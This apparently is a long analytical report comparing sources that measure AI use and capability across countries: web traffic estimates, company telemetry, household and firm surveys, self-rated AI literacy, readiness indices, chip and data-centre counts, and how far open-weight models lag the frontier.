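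Researchers can use web traffic data to study competing chatbots without access to any chatbot maker's records. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu and Wang, 2025) estimated that the 40 most popular generative AI tools drew nearly three billion visits in March 2024. An update under the same title (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025) followed 60 tools up to mid-2025. The data comes from Semrush, an analytics company that combines the browsing records of large panels of users with tracking codes and server logs, and uses machine learning to estimate visits and visitors for each site and country.

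ChatGPT received 77 percent of the traffic to the 60 tools in April 2025. Liu and colleagues found that 24 percent of internet users in high-income countries used it. The share was 5.8 percent in the upper-middle-income group, 4.7 percent in the lower-middle-income group and only 0.7 percent in the poorest group.

The web traffic contradicts the conclusion that Misra and colleagues drew about internet users. It suggests that people who are online in poorly connected countries use AI far less than people online elsewhere, while Microsoft's method suggests that they use it about as much. Microsoft estimates that 20.1 percent of India's internet users and 35.5 percent of Canada's use AI. The World Bank researchers' averages for the two countries' income groups, which cover only ChatGPT, are 4.7 and 24 percent. The Microsoft figure is about one and a half times the web-traffic figure for Canada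 but more than four times for India.

The two sources probably err in opposite directions. Microsoft extrapolates from people with Windows computers. In India, these people are likely to be richer and more educated than the many who own only a phone, so Microsoft's estimate for India may well be too high. Semrush captures website visits much better than use inside apps, so it probably undercounts people who mostly use AI through a phone app. The true gap in AI use between internet users in rich and poor countries is likely to be somewhere between the two estimates.

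Mollins, Descubes and colleagues (2026), in *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, made a similar estimate for the OECD's AI website with data from Similarweb, a competitor of Semrush. They count each person who visits the website of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini in a month once, then divide by total population. Their average for 37 countries rose from about 18 percent in January 2025 to 28 percent in January 2026. Singapore had the highest share, at 63 percent.

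Mollins and colleagues' figure for Singapore, 63 percent, almost exactly matches Microsoft's for the first quarter of 2026, but the two are not comparable because Microsoft divides by people aged 15 to 64 and Mollins and colleagues divide by the whole population. If seven in ten residents were of working age and included all the users, 63 percent of the population would be 90 percent of working-age people. Still, Microsoft, Anthropic and Similarweb all place Singapore at or near the top, so its high rank is fairly safe. The United Arab Emirates' first place has less support because Mollins and colleagues do not cover the country.

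### Why the sources disagree

The table compares the sources for eight countries. The last column gives the average for each country's income group, so it shows roughly what level to expect and is not a measurement of the country itself.

| Country | Microsoft's AI User Share, first half of 2025 | Anthropic's index for Claude, 2025 | ChatGPT users among internet users, income-group average, April 2025 |
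|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 58.6% | 4.6 | 24% |
| Canada | 33.5% | 2.9 | 24% |
| United States | 26.3% | above 1 (21.6% of all use) | 24% |
| China | 15.4% | Claude not offered | ChatGPT not offered |
| India | 14.2% | 0.27 | 4.7% |
| Indonesia | 11.7% | 0.36 | 5.8% |
| Nigeria | 8.7% (regional average) | 0.2 | 4.7% |
| Russia | 7.6% | Claude not offered | ChatGPT not offered |

The five countries with a score from both companies rank in the same order, except that India and Indonesia swap places, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.9. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because Anthropic chose the five to illustrate very high and very low use, and even fairly poor measures would distinguish Singapore from Nigeria. The two companies' data differ far more in the size of the gaps between countries than in their order. Singapore's figure is four times India's in Microsoft's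 data and 17 times in Anthropic's.

Product availability affects China and Russia most. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its chatbot in either country, so a low count of Claude or ChatGPT users in China reflects company policy and government rules, and readers can infer almost nothing from it about Chinese demand for AI. Users turn to local products instead. Liu and colleagues found that several Chinese tools, such as ByteDance's Doubao, get more than 90 percent of their traffic from within China. Local products matter elsewhere too. Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, gets 69 percent of its traffic from Europe.

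The version of Microsoft's site list that Misra and colleagues published includes Chinese tools (DeepSeek, Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen) and Russian ones (Alice and GigaChat), but not Doubao. This omission makes China's growth in AI use hard to interpret. Misra and colleagues found that China's AI User Share rose from 8 to 20 percent in the months after DeepSeek released its model in January 2025, while the American share stayed around 25 percent. Many of the added users were probably new to AI, but anyone who had been using Doubao and then tried DeepSeek would also have appeared to be new.

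The figure for China also depends on the period. Misra and colleagues report 15.4 percent in their country table, which averages over months going back to late 2024, and 20 percent at the end of the series. They warn that Microsoft's telemetry is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) includes the same warning with its copy of the data.

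People who use a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through a server elsewhere, can appear in the wrong country. Liu and colleagues expect this to distort small and offshore economies more than large ones. If 500,000 people in countries without ChatGPT reached it through servers in a country with four million working-age people, they would add 12.5 percentage points to that country's usage rate. The same people would add about 0.2 points to the rate in the United States. VPN use might explain some of the odd results at the top of traffic rankings, though Misra and colleagues suspect that a few very heavy users are the cause.

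Price probably widens the gap for Claude. A $20 monthly subscription would cost $240 a year, which is 15 percent of GDP per head in Nigeria and 0.3 percent in Singapore. Free versions usually limit how much a person can do.

Language is another likely cause. Microsoft attributes much of South Korea's rise to OpenAI's GPT-5, which handled Korean far better than earlier models. It gives a similar explanation for Japan, noting that the scores of successive OpenAI models on a standard knowledge test in Japanese rose from about 50 to 80 percent between 2023 and 2024. The timing fits, but the evidence doesn't separate the effect of better language skills from that of national policy or new local AI services, both of which Microsoft also mentions for Japan.

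Companies' usage data differ in how much weight they give heavy users. Ten programmers who each start 100 conversations a month produce as much use as 100 students who each start ten. A measure of use, like Anthropic's, would count the two groups equally, while a measure of users, like Microsoft's, would count ten times as many students as programmers. This may be why rich countries lead by more in Anthropic's data. Liu and colleagues found that visits per ChatGPT user grew by 56 percent in high-income countries in the year to April 2025 and by about 41 to 44 percent in the others.

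All of these sources miss much business use of AI. If a bank builds a model into its own software, its 10,000 clerks may use AI all day without visiting a listed site or opening Claude.ai. A country whose firms adopt AI this way could appear to lag behind one whose students chat with ChatGPT in a browser. Agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, make the problem worse. Coding agents were involved in about 83,000 merged code changes on GitHub in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026, a 28-fold increase that a count of users would not capture.

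### Publishers with a product to sell

Microsoft and Anthropic both sell products whose use they measure. Microsoft's measure includes Copilot, which it promotes within Windows, so its marketing can raise the share of Windows users who visit an AI site. Misra and colleagues recommend that governments invest in internet access and digital skills. This may be sound advice, but the investment would also bring Microsoft more customers. Anthropic has less room to influence its index in this way, but its choice of where to offer Claude determines which countries can have a meaningful score.

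Outsiders can check only parts of the work. Both companies let anyone download their country results, but the telemetry behind Microsoft's estimates is private. Semrush and Similarweb don't make chatbots, but their algorithms are private too. Liu and colleagues warn that Semrush sometimes revises past figures when it changes its algorithms.

The publishers state many of these limits. Microsoft writes that "no single metric is perfect, and this one is no exception". Misra and colleagues say their measure is biased towards desktop computers and Microsoft's own users, assumes people behave similarly on other platforms, and would improve with data from mobile apps and web traffic. Newspapers rarely include such warnings when they print the ranking.

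### Comparison with household surveys

A household survey can reach people who don't appear in any company's records. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, first asked about generative AI in its 2025 survey of how households use technology. According to Our World in Data's *Share of people in European countries using generative AI tools* (2026), national statistical institutes interviewed about 330,000 people aged 16 to 74 in the EU, in person, by telephone or online. They asked whether each person had used a generative AI tool in the past three months to create content such as text, images, code or video.

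The sources define a user so differently that their percentages can't be compared directly.

| Source | What counts | Period | Divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurostat survey | People who say they used a generative AI tool | Past three months | People aged 16 to 74 |
| Microsoft | Estimated visitors to listed AI sites and apps | Half a year or a quarter | People aged 15 to 64 |
| Mollins and colleagues | Visitors to the ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini websites | One month | Everyone |
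| Liu and colleagues | ChatGPT visitors | One month | Internet users |
| Anthropic | Amount of Claude.ai use | Sample period | Share of working-age people |

Eurostat's figure for the EU is just under 33 percent, while the 22 EU countries in Microsoft's table for the first half of 2025 have an unweighted average of 27.6 percent. The gap is harder to explain because Eurostat's age range includes more retired people, who use AI much less than others and should lower its figure. CX Network's *Generative AI used by more than one third of people across OECD* reports OECD survey data showing retired people's low use, compared with 41.1 percent of employed people and three-quarters of students who had used generative AI.

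The survey figure could be higher than Microsoft's for several reasons. Mollins and colleagues point out that some people use AI only through apps, or count the AI summaries in Google's search results as AI use. Blending would lower Microsoft's estimates for countries where few people share data. Survey answers also contain errors.

Mollins and colleagues report that, across countries, their web-traffic estimates have a correlation of 0.63 with Eurostat's survey and 0.78 with Microsoft's estimates. They call both correlations strong, but 0.63 is modest for two measures of nearly the same behaviour in the same year. At that level, differences in web traffic account for only about 40 percent of the variation between countries in the survey.

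These coefficients say almost nothing about whether Microsoft's ranking agrees with Eurostat's. If two measures correlate with a third at 0.63 and 0.78, their correlation with each other can be anything from about 0.01 to 0.98:

(0.63 × 0.78) ± √((1 − 0.63²) × (1 − 0.78²)) = 0.49 ± 0.49

Even those limits are approximate, because the range assumes that all the correlations cover the same countries, and they don't. The direct comparison would be easy to make, since Microsoft and Eurostat both publish figures for most EU countries, but hard to generalise from. Europe has the best surveys for checking Microsoft's estimates, but it's where Microsoft does the most blending, so a poor match there might not mean that its figures for Canada or Brazil are equally poor.

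## How accurately do people, firms and governments judge their own AI ability?

Surveys reach people who don't appear in any company's records, but they are accurate only if respondents know the answer and are willing to give it. Some respondents make honest mistakes, and others describe themselves as they would like to be seen. Both errors can occur without the deliberate misreporting that a government might use to improve its ranking.

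### Self-ratings and test scores

Most questionnaires on AI literacy, meaning the knowledge and skill to use AI sensibly, ask people to rate themselves. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) pooled three studies in which adults rated their own AI literacy and then took a test. The correlation was 0.055, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.16, so the ratings barely predicted the scores. One research programme ran all three studies on German-speaking adults, using versions of the same self-rating questionnaire, so the result may partly reflect that questionnaire.

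Tests seem to be a sounder measure of AI ability than self-ratings. Scores on the 51-question test introduced in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) correlated at 0.58 with scores on another knowledge test but at 0.04 with self-ratings.

People both overrate and underrate their AI ability. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked 288 Taiwanese teachers and trainee teachers to agree or disagree with 15 statements, such as "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks", and to answer 25 multiple-choice questions set in classroom situations. The two sets of answers were only weakly related. When Zhang and colleagues grouped the teachers by their pattern of answers, some groups overrated themselves, others underrated themselves, and one group, among teachers with no AI training, scored low on both measures.

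"Skilled" has no fixed meaning, so a teacher who says she is skilled at using AI may only be comparing herself with her colleagues. Questions about behaviour should be easier to answer, but people are bad at remembering how much they do something. A meta-analysis by Parry and colleagues (2021) found an average correlation of about 0.38 between people's reports of their digital media use and device logs.

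People report their AI use more accurately when they only have to say whether they used it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), researchers randomly allowed some students to use AI for a learning task and gave them ChatGPT accounts. Permission raised AI use by 65.9 percentage points according to the account records and by 60.9 according to the students. The students were less accurate about what they had used it for, and underreported drafting and editing text compared with the conversation logs.

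### Embarrassment and enthusiasm

Of all the ways students use AI, writing is the one they have most reason to play down. For *Underreporting of AI Use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) asked 338 university students about their own and their peers' AI use. About 60 percent said they used AI, but the students estimated that 90 percent of their peers did. Other students, asked to explain the gap, mostly mentioned shame and fear of seeming incompetent. Ling, Kale and Imas conclude that surveys underestimate AI use in education. But, as KQED points out, the students may also have overestimated their peers' use, so the 30-point gap is probably an upper limit on under-reporting.

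Workers also worry about their image. In an experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers became much keener to signal confidence in their own judgement when they learned that future employers could see whether they had relied on AI more than average. In a survey of 48,340 people by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 57 percent of employees admitted to hiding their use of AI at work, according to Briefly's *Researchers asked almost 50,000 people how they use AI*. Because they admitted this to researchers, such secrecy probably distorts surveys of managers more than surveys of workers.

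Where managers push AI, workers can feel pressure to hide that they avoid it. In a survey of 918 employed Americans by Omni Calculator (2026), 26 percent said they had avoided or refused AI without telling their manager or team. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, suggests that the bias in reporting has changed direction. Firms and employees may have played down their AI use when it looked like a security risk, while senior leaders may now feel pressed to report it as a sign of efficiency. If so, some of the growth in reported adoption comes from a greater willingness to report it.

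### Developers who misjudged their own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), by the research nonprofit METR, is the best-known test of whether people can judge what AI does for their work. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from software projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, so their later estimate was off by about 40 percentage points.

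The slowdown itself is out of date. In August 2025 METR started a second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, although the confidence interval runs from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new recruits took 4 percent less. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

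People's judgement of AI has become harder to check because the keenest users no longer agree to the comparison that would test it. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked instead how much more valuable their work had become, the medians ranged from 1.4 to two times, depending on the wording. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains. METR could check the public output of two people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain, and concluded that both had overstated it. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, so the respondents may have been unusually enthusiastic about AI.

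### Firms that call themselves ready

The AI Readiness Index from the networking company Cisco is based on executives' answers about their whole firm, so they have to judge other people's work as well as their own. Cisco (2025) surveyed 8,000 senior IT and business leaders in charge of AI strategy at organisations with more than 500 employees, across 30 markets. According to Cisco's *AI Readiness Index Look-up Tool*, firms that score 86 or more out of 100 are "fully prepared". Cisco calls these firms Pacesetters, and they made up about 13 percent of the sample in each of the last three years.

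Thirteen percent is modest, so Cisco's respondents are not simply boasting. But the figure is surprisingly stable, given that the share of American firms using AI grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025. Perhaps leaders judge readiness against a standard that rises as the technology improves. The organisations' plans also exceed their preparations. Cisco found that 83 percent plan to deploy AI agents, but 31 percent say they are fully equipped to control and secure them, and only 18 percent have finalised their uses for AI.

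Cisco also reports that about 90 percent of Pacesetters see gains in profitability, productivity and innovation, compared with about 60 percent of all firms, and concludes that value follows readiness. But the same person rated both the readiness and the gains. An optimistic leader will rate both highly, which would produce a correlation even if readiness did nothing for profits. Cisco also sells network equipment and counts flexible networks as part of readiness.

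Country figures from the survey are even harder to interpret. BusinessWorld's *Twelve percent of Philippine firms identified as AI ‘Pacesetters’, says Cisco* puts the Philippines close to the worldwide share of Pacesetters. It also reports that 50 percent of Philippine firms called themselves fully equipped to control and secure AI agents, compared with Cisco's worldwide figure of 31 percent. Either Philippine firms are unusually good at securing agents, or their leaders have a lower standard for calling a firm fully equipped.

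Firms are much better at predicting whether they will use AI at all. Around the start of 2025, about 9 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they planned to use it within six months, and by the end of June roughly that share were using it. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts actual use between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to early May 2026, only slightly below what firms had forecast for the first half of 2026.

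### Why American adoption is 18, 41 or 78 percent

Even a simple question about AI use gets very different answers depending on who is asked and how the replies are combined. Allen compares three American surveys from the end of 2025, and the table adds a fourth figure from a Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026).

| Survey | Who answers | What the figure measures | Result |
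|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau business survey | Firms | Share of firms using AI in any business function | 18% |
| Census Bureau supplement | Firms | The same, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Share of the labour force using generative AI at work | 41% |
| Atlanta Fed executive survey | Senior executives | Share of the labour force in firms that have adopted AI | 78% |

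Weighting firms by employment affects the measured adoption rate because firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of American firms but employ 27 percent of workers, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9 percent and employ 56 percent. In a hypothetical case, 15 percent of the smallest firms use AI, as do 25 and 30 percent of the two groups in between and 60 percent of the largest. The adoption rate would then be 16 percent if each firm counted once and 43 percent if firms were weighted by their number of employees.

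Allen thinks these differences in sampling and units explain most of the variation. That is doubtful for the widest gap, because weighting by employees raises the Census Bureau's estimate from 18 to 32 percent, still 46 points below the executive survey for almost the same months. Wording and the choice of respondent probably account for a good part of the rest. About one in ten respondents to the Census Bureau's survey say they don't know whether their firm uses AI, while the executives are better informed and have more reason to sound up to date.

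The Census Bureau's change to its own survey question shows the effect of wording most clearly. Until late 2025, it asked whether a firm had used AI "in producing goods or services". In November it began asking about "any of its business functions", and measured adoption rose from about 10 to 17 percent, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). Among European firms that use AI, the most common use is marketing and sales (35 percent), and only about 21 percent use it in production, so the old question left out most of what firms do with AI.

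The old wording also distorted comparisons between countries. American workers reported more AI use than European workers, but American firms seemed to trail European ones. Eurostat asks firms whether they use any of eight listed AI technologies for any purpose. In early 2025, about 7 percent of American firms used AI in production, compared with an EU average of about 4 percent. In Europe, use for any purpose is on average five times as common as use in production. Economists at the St. Louis Fed applied the European pattern to the American figure and predicted that 34 percent of American firms used AI for some purpose.

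Half as many firms reported using AI when asked the new question. The economists suspect that a list of eight named technologies reminds respondents of uses that a single general question doesn't, and reported rates were indeed higher in special Census Bureau surveys with longer lists. Until the United States and Europe ask firms the same question, their figures can't show which has more firms using AI.

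### Governments that fill in the form

Ministries answer questionnaires too, and the accuracy of their answers depends heavily on what proof the publisher requires. For the Global Cybersecurity Index, each government names a contact person to complete a questionnaire from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Governments support their answers with links and documents, which ITU staff check. If a government doesn't reply, the staff gather what they can from public sources. Documents can establish whether a country has a cybercrime law or an emergency response team, but not whether the team would cope with a serious attack, which an official who runs it is badly placed to judge.

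The Readiness Assessment Methodology helps governments carry out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. An independent expert or research group usually compiles the answers with a national team that includes officials. The resulting country report gives recommendations but no score, so a government gains little by overstating its readiness. However, the expert still depends on officials for much of the information, and the reports can't be used to rank countries.

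The Global Index on Responsible AI uses researchers' answers rather than governments' own. Adeleke and colleagues describe a network of more than 160 researchers, reviewers and coordinators covering 135 countries and jurisdictions. A researcher in each country finds laws, programmes and reports in the original language and must submit a public source for every coding decision. A coordinator or regional supervisor reviews the answers, a separate global reviewer checks them again, and a central team then compares countries with one another. The 2026 edition contains 68,138 data points produced this way.

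Independent coders remove one source of inflated scores, because officials no longer rate their own work. But much of what a researcher can find about a national AI programme is the government's own description of it. Puerta Pereira lists as a limitation of the first edition that its scores depended on the available self-reported data.

### When bias changes a ranking

Like overstated skills on LinkedIn profiles, these errors distort a comparison between countries only if their size differs from one country to another. The gap between two countries' self-ratings has two parts:

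gap in self-ratings = gap in true ability + gap in bias

The table shows three invented countries whose people rate their own ability out of 100.

| Country | Average test score | Self-rating, everyone 10 points too high | Self-rating, unequal bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 70 | 63 (3 too high) |
| B | 55 | 65 | 65 (10 too high) |
| C | 50 | 60 | 68 (18 too high) |

If every country overstates its ability by ten points, the ranking and the gaps between countries stay the same. Min-max rescaling would also remove this bias, because the extra ten points cancel when the publisher subtracts the lowest value. But if the bias differs between countries, even an ordinary amount can reverse the ranking.

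The very weak correlation between individuals' ratings and scores does not by itself make a national average unreliable. If people err at random, their errors largely cancel in a sample of a thousand. But a larger sample does not reduce an error that most people in a country share.

If people who know little about a subject overrate themselves most, self-ratings will overstate ability most in countries where AI knowledge is scarce, as in country C. The mix of industries can also make the bias in firms' reports differ between countries. The Census Bureau's change to its question raised measured adoption by 159 percent in manufacturing and by 47 percent in professional services, so the old wording would understate adoption more in an economy based on manufacturing than in one based on professional services.

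People in different countries also use rating scales differently. Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995) found that, on seven-point scales, Japanese and Taiwanese secondary-school students chose the midpoint more often than American and Canadian students did, and Americans chose the extremes more often than the other three groups. The differences were small and rarely altered the comparison of averages, so they probably don't explain large gaps between countries.

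Small differences in how executives answer surveys can reorder countries with close scores. Six ratings by business executives, each on a scale from 1 to 7, make up about 24 percent of the score in the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, if the inputs count equally within each part. If executives in one country habitually answered half a point lower than executives elsewhere would in the same conditions, the country's score would drop by about 0.02, more than Denmark's 0.01 lead over the United States when the index launched in 2024. The drop would be larger if countries' ratings actually span only part of the scale.

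### Remedies and how well they work

Replacing self-ratings with test questions means the results don't depend on how people judge themselves. Verí reports that scores on a 20-question test of generative AI predicted how well students did on tasks with AI better than their own ratings did. Another test has only 12 questions, short enough to add to a national survey. But to compare countries, a test also has to work the same way in each of them. A 2024 review of 16 AI literacy questionnaires and tests found that nobody had checked whether any of them worked the same way across cultures. One of Zhang and colleagues' questions is about the mobile game *Identity V*, and would puzzle teachers in countries where few people play it.

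Another remedy is to have respondents also rate an invented person, described in a short text called a vignette, as a common reference point for their self-ratings. The vignette might say that Maria uses a chatbot to write emails but can't tell when it gives a false answer. Suppose people in one country give themselves 4 out of 5 on average and Maria 4.5, while people in another give themselves 3 and Maria 2. The first country has the higher self-rating, but the second probably has the more skilled users, because they place themselves above Maria while people in the first place themselves below her.

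King and colleagues (2004) used such vignettes to compare how much say people in China and Mexico felt they had in government. Chinese respondents rated their own influence higher than Mexican respondents did, but adjusting for how each group rated the vignettes reversed the order. The method assumes that people judge Maria by the standard they apply to themselves, and that respondents everywhere understand her situation in the same way. Later tests, many of them in health surveys, have not always supported these assumptions.

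Researchers can study embarrassing behavior by hiding each person's answer. Nguyen and Goto (2024) did this with Vietnamese undergraduates in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, using a list experiment. Half the respondents in a list experiment see a list of harmless activities, the other half see the same list plus the sensitive one, and each person says only how many apply. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40 percent have done the sensitive thing. With 500 people in each half and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error is about 12 points either way, which is too wide to rank similar countries. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of research on social desirability bias, warns that such techniques sometimes confuse respondents or make a question seem more sensitive.

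An inexpensive check on self-reports is to ask someone else. METR recommends surveying managers or productivity researchers about the people they oversee, because they might give more grounded answers. But Allen cites evidence that senior leaders expect larger productivity gains from AI than workers do. Managers may know more about output but still share their firm's optimism.

Document checks work best for governments, since laws and budgets leave records, but some countries' records are more complete than others'. Adeleke and colleagues deduct points for AI systems that pose unacceptable risk, such as social scoring. Governments publicise their strategies but not usually these systems, so researchers have to rely on journalists, courts and civil-society groups to expose them. Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge that such evidence is harder to find where civil society is weak or information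 is restricted. A government that silences its critics may therefore lose fewer points than one that tolerates them.

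## Do the indicators track a country's ability to build advanced AI?

A government's claim to be ready for AI can be hard to check, but a country that builds advanced AI produces models that outsiders can count and test. Indicators of this ability can therefore be checked against better measures than exist for most abilities. The main measures are the number of notable models a country's developers release, the computing power on its territory, its models' scores in independent tests, and how much time its best models lag behind the world's best. All four put the United States and China far ahead of other countries, but they are much less useful for ranking the rest.

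### Whose model is it?

Epoch AI keeps a database of notable models, which Stanford HAI uses to count models by country. The 2025 count is 59 for the United States, 35 for China, eight for South Korea, and one each for Britain, France, Canada, Singapore and Hong Kong. Epoch AI's staff pick the models by hand, for reasons such as state-of-the-art results, historical significance or frequent citation, so the database does not include every model. They also keep adding older models, so the counts for past years change.

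A model counts for a country if at least one author of the paper that introduced it works for an institution based there. A model whose paper has authors in Beijing and Singapore therefore counts once for China and once for Singapore. The counts for the eight places add up to 107, but the database has only 102 models for the year, so at least five are double counts.

Multinational companies cause a larger problem. Google released 14 notable models in 2025. Britain's total is one, so at most one of the 14 counted as British, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. If half of them had also counted for Britain, it would be about level with South Korea. Either way of counting is defensible, because researchers in Britain can evidently help to build such models, but an American company decides what they build.

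The count also gives every notable model equal weight. OpenAI released 20 in 2025 and Anthropic seven, yet Anthropic had the top-performing model in March 2026. In a smaller country, the total can depend on one firm. LG AI Research, a conglomerate's laboratory, released four of South Korea's eight.

### Who has the chips?

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, including Chinese-made chips. The estimate relies mainly on customs records, which work well because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). The American share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only 10 percent of the computing power, which implies that the average chip in China is about half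 as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

Customs records can miss smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the upper end most of that computing power would have been smuggled. Part of the evidence is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their own figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because the data are so incomplete.

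Ownership matters as much as location. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 positions and records separately which ones a country's firms hold and which ones operate on its territory. Swiss-based companies hold nine positions, but only one position operates in Switzerland. Vietnam's own firms hold one position, while four operate in Vietnam. Computing power is also easy to misattribute, because five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025. If one of them filled a data centre in the Emirates with chips for its own use, the Emirates' share of computing power would rise, but the country's ability to build models might not.

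The number of data centres in a country is a poor measure of its computing power. Germany has 529 and China 449, but Stanford HAI warns that such counts ignore size, computing capacity and use. They also include data centres not built for AI. Three of the 60 or so largest AI data centres in the world are in China (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

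### How many months behind?

The most direct criterion compares the models themselves. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters, while the best American models are closed. The gap between open and closed models is therefore a rough measure of how far China trails the United States. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures it in days, using an index of test results from the firm Artificial Analysis:

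lag = date of comparison − date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score

The best open-weight model on December 3, 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on September 1, 93 days earlier. The lag is 64 days if measured to November 4, when Moonshot released the weights, and 52 days if measured to October 23, when it first offered the model online. The October date seems best for judging China's ability to build models, since a developer's decision to release weights has little to do with its skill.

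The lag grows by a day every day until a better model comes out. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind at its release in July, and would have been about six months behind by late October if no other open model had overtaken it. A country can therefore appear several months further behind the day before a release than the day after.

Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* covers general ability and reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain, both cover hacking and other cybersecurity tasks. *How far behind are open models?* separates benchmarks with public questions from those with private ones.

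| Source | What the tests cover | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, recent models | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
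| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The lag is longer on private benchmarks, perhaps because public questions end up in training data or because developers train their models for well-known tests. A national lag based only on public tests may therefore be an underestimate. It may also be an underestimate because American laboratories have stronger models that they haven't released. But some Chinese companies keep their best models closed, so a lag based on open-weight models could be an overestimate.

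Test scores are themselves composite indices, and they can rank the same models differently. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 53. Epoch AI's own index ranks Astra higher, and *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives a 72 percent probability that Astra is the more capable of the two.

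### Eight countries side by side

The table compares three indicators with two criteria. The composite rank is from the November 2024 edition of Stanford's Vibrancy Tool, which covers 2023. The LinkedIn column ranks countries by relative AI skill penetration, and the usage column gives Microsoft's estimates for the first half of 2025.

| Country | Composite rank | LinkedIn rank | People using AI | Notable models, 2025 | Data centres, 2025 |
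|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 2 | 26.3% | 59 | 5,427 |
| China | 2 | not covered | 15.4% | 35 | 449 |
| Britain | 3 | 4 or lower | – | 1 | 523 |
| India | 4 | 1 | 14.2% | not shown | 153 |
| United Arab Emirates | 5 | 4 or lower | 59.4% | not shown | outside top 15 |
| France | 6 | 4 or lower | 40.9% | 1 | 322 |
| South Korea | 7 | 4 or lower | 25.9% | 8 | outside top 15 |
| Israel | 9 or lower | 6 or lower | – | not shown | outside top 15 |

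A dash marks a figure left out of the comparison. India, the Emirates and Israel are marked "not shown" because Stanford HAI's chart of models covers only selected places, so the label doesn't mean zero. The six smaller countries and the rest of the world together account for the 18 percent of AI computing power outside the United States and China.

The composite ranking matches the count of notable models for the United States and China, but not for the countries ranked below them. South Korea ranks seventh on the composite, yet it has by far the most notable models of the countries ranked third to seventh that have a model count. Usage is almost unrelated to the model count. Of the six countries with usage figures, the two with the most notable models rank third and fifth in usage.

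### China: frontier-class models, few platform records

LinkedIn provides no data on mainland China, and Microsoft's estimate of AI use there was almost the same as the world average of 15.1 percent. China ranked 31st in the IMF's 2024 index, which draws on perceptions and government statistics. From this information alone, one would have expected China to be a middling AI power.

Chinese developers were close behind the leaders. In a composite of benchmarks by the research firm SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025, and by March 2026 the leading American model was only 2.7 percent ahead. Kimi K3.1 Pro has three trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). In October it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's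 index, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, both at 53, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5.

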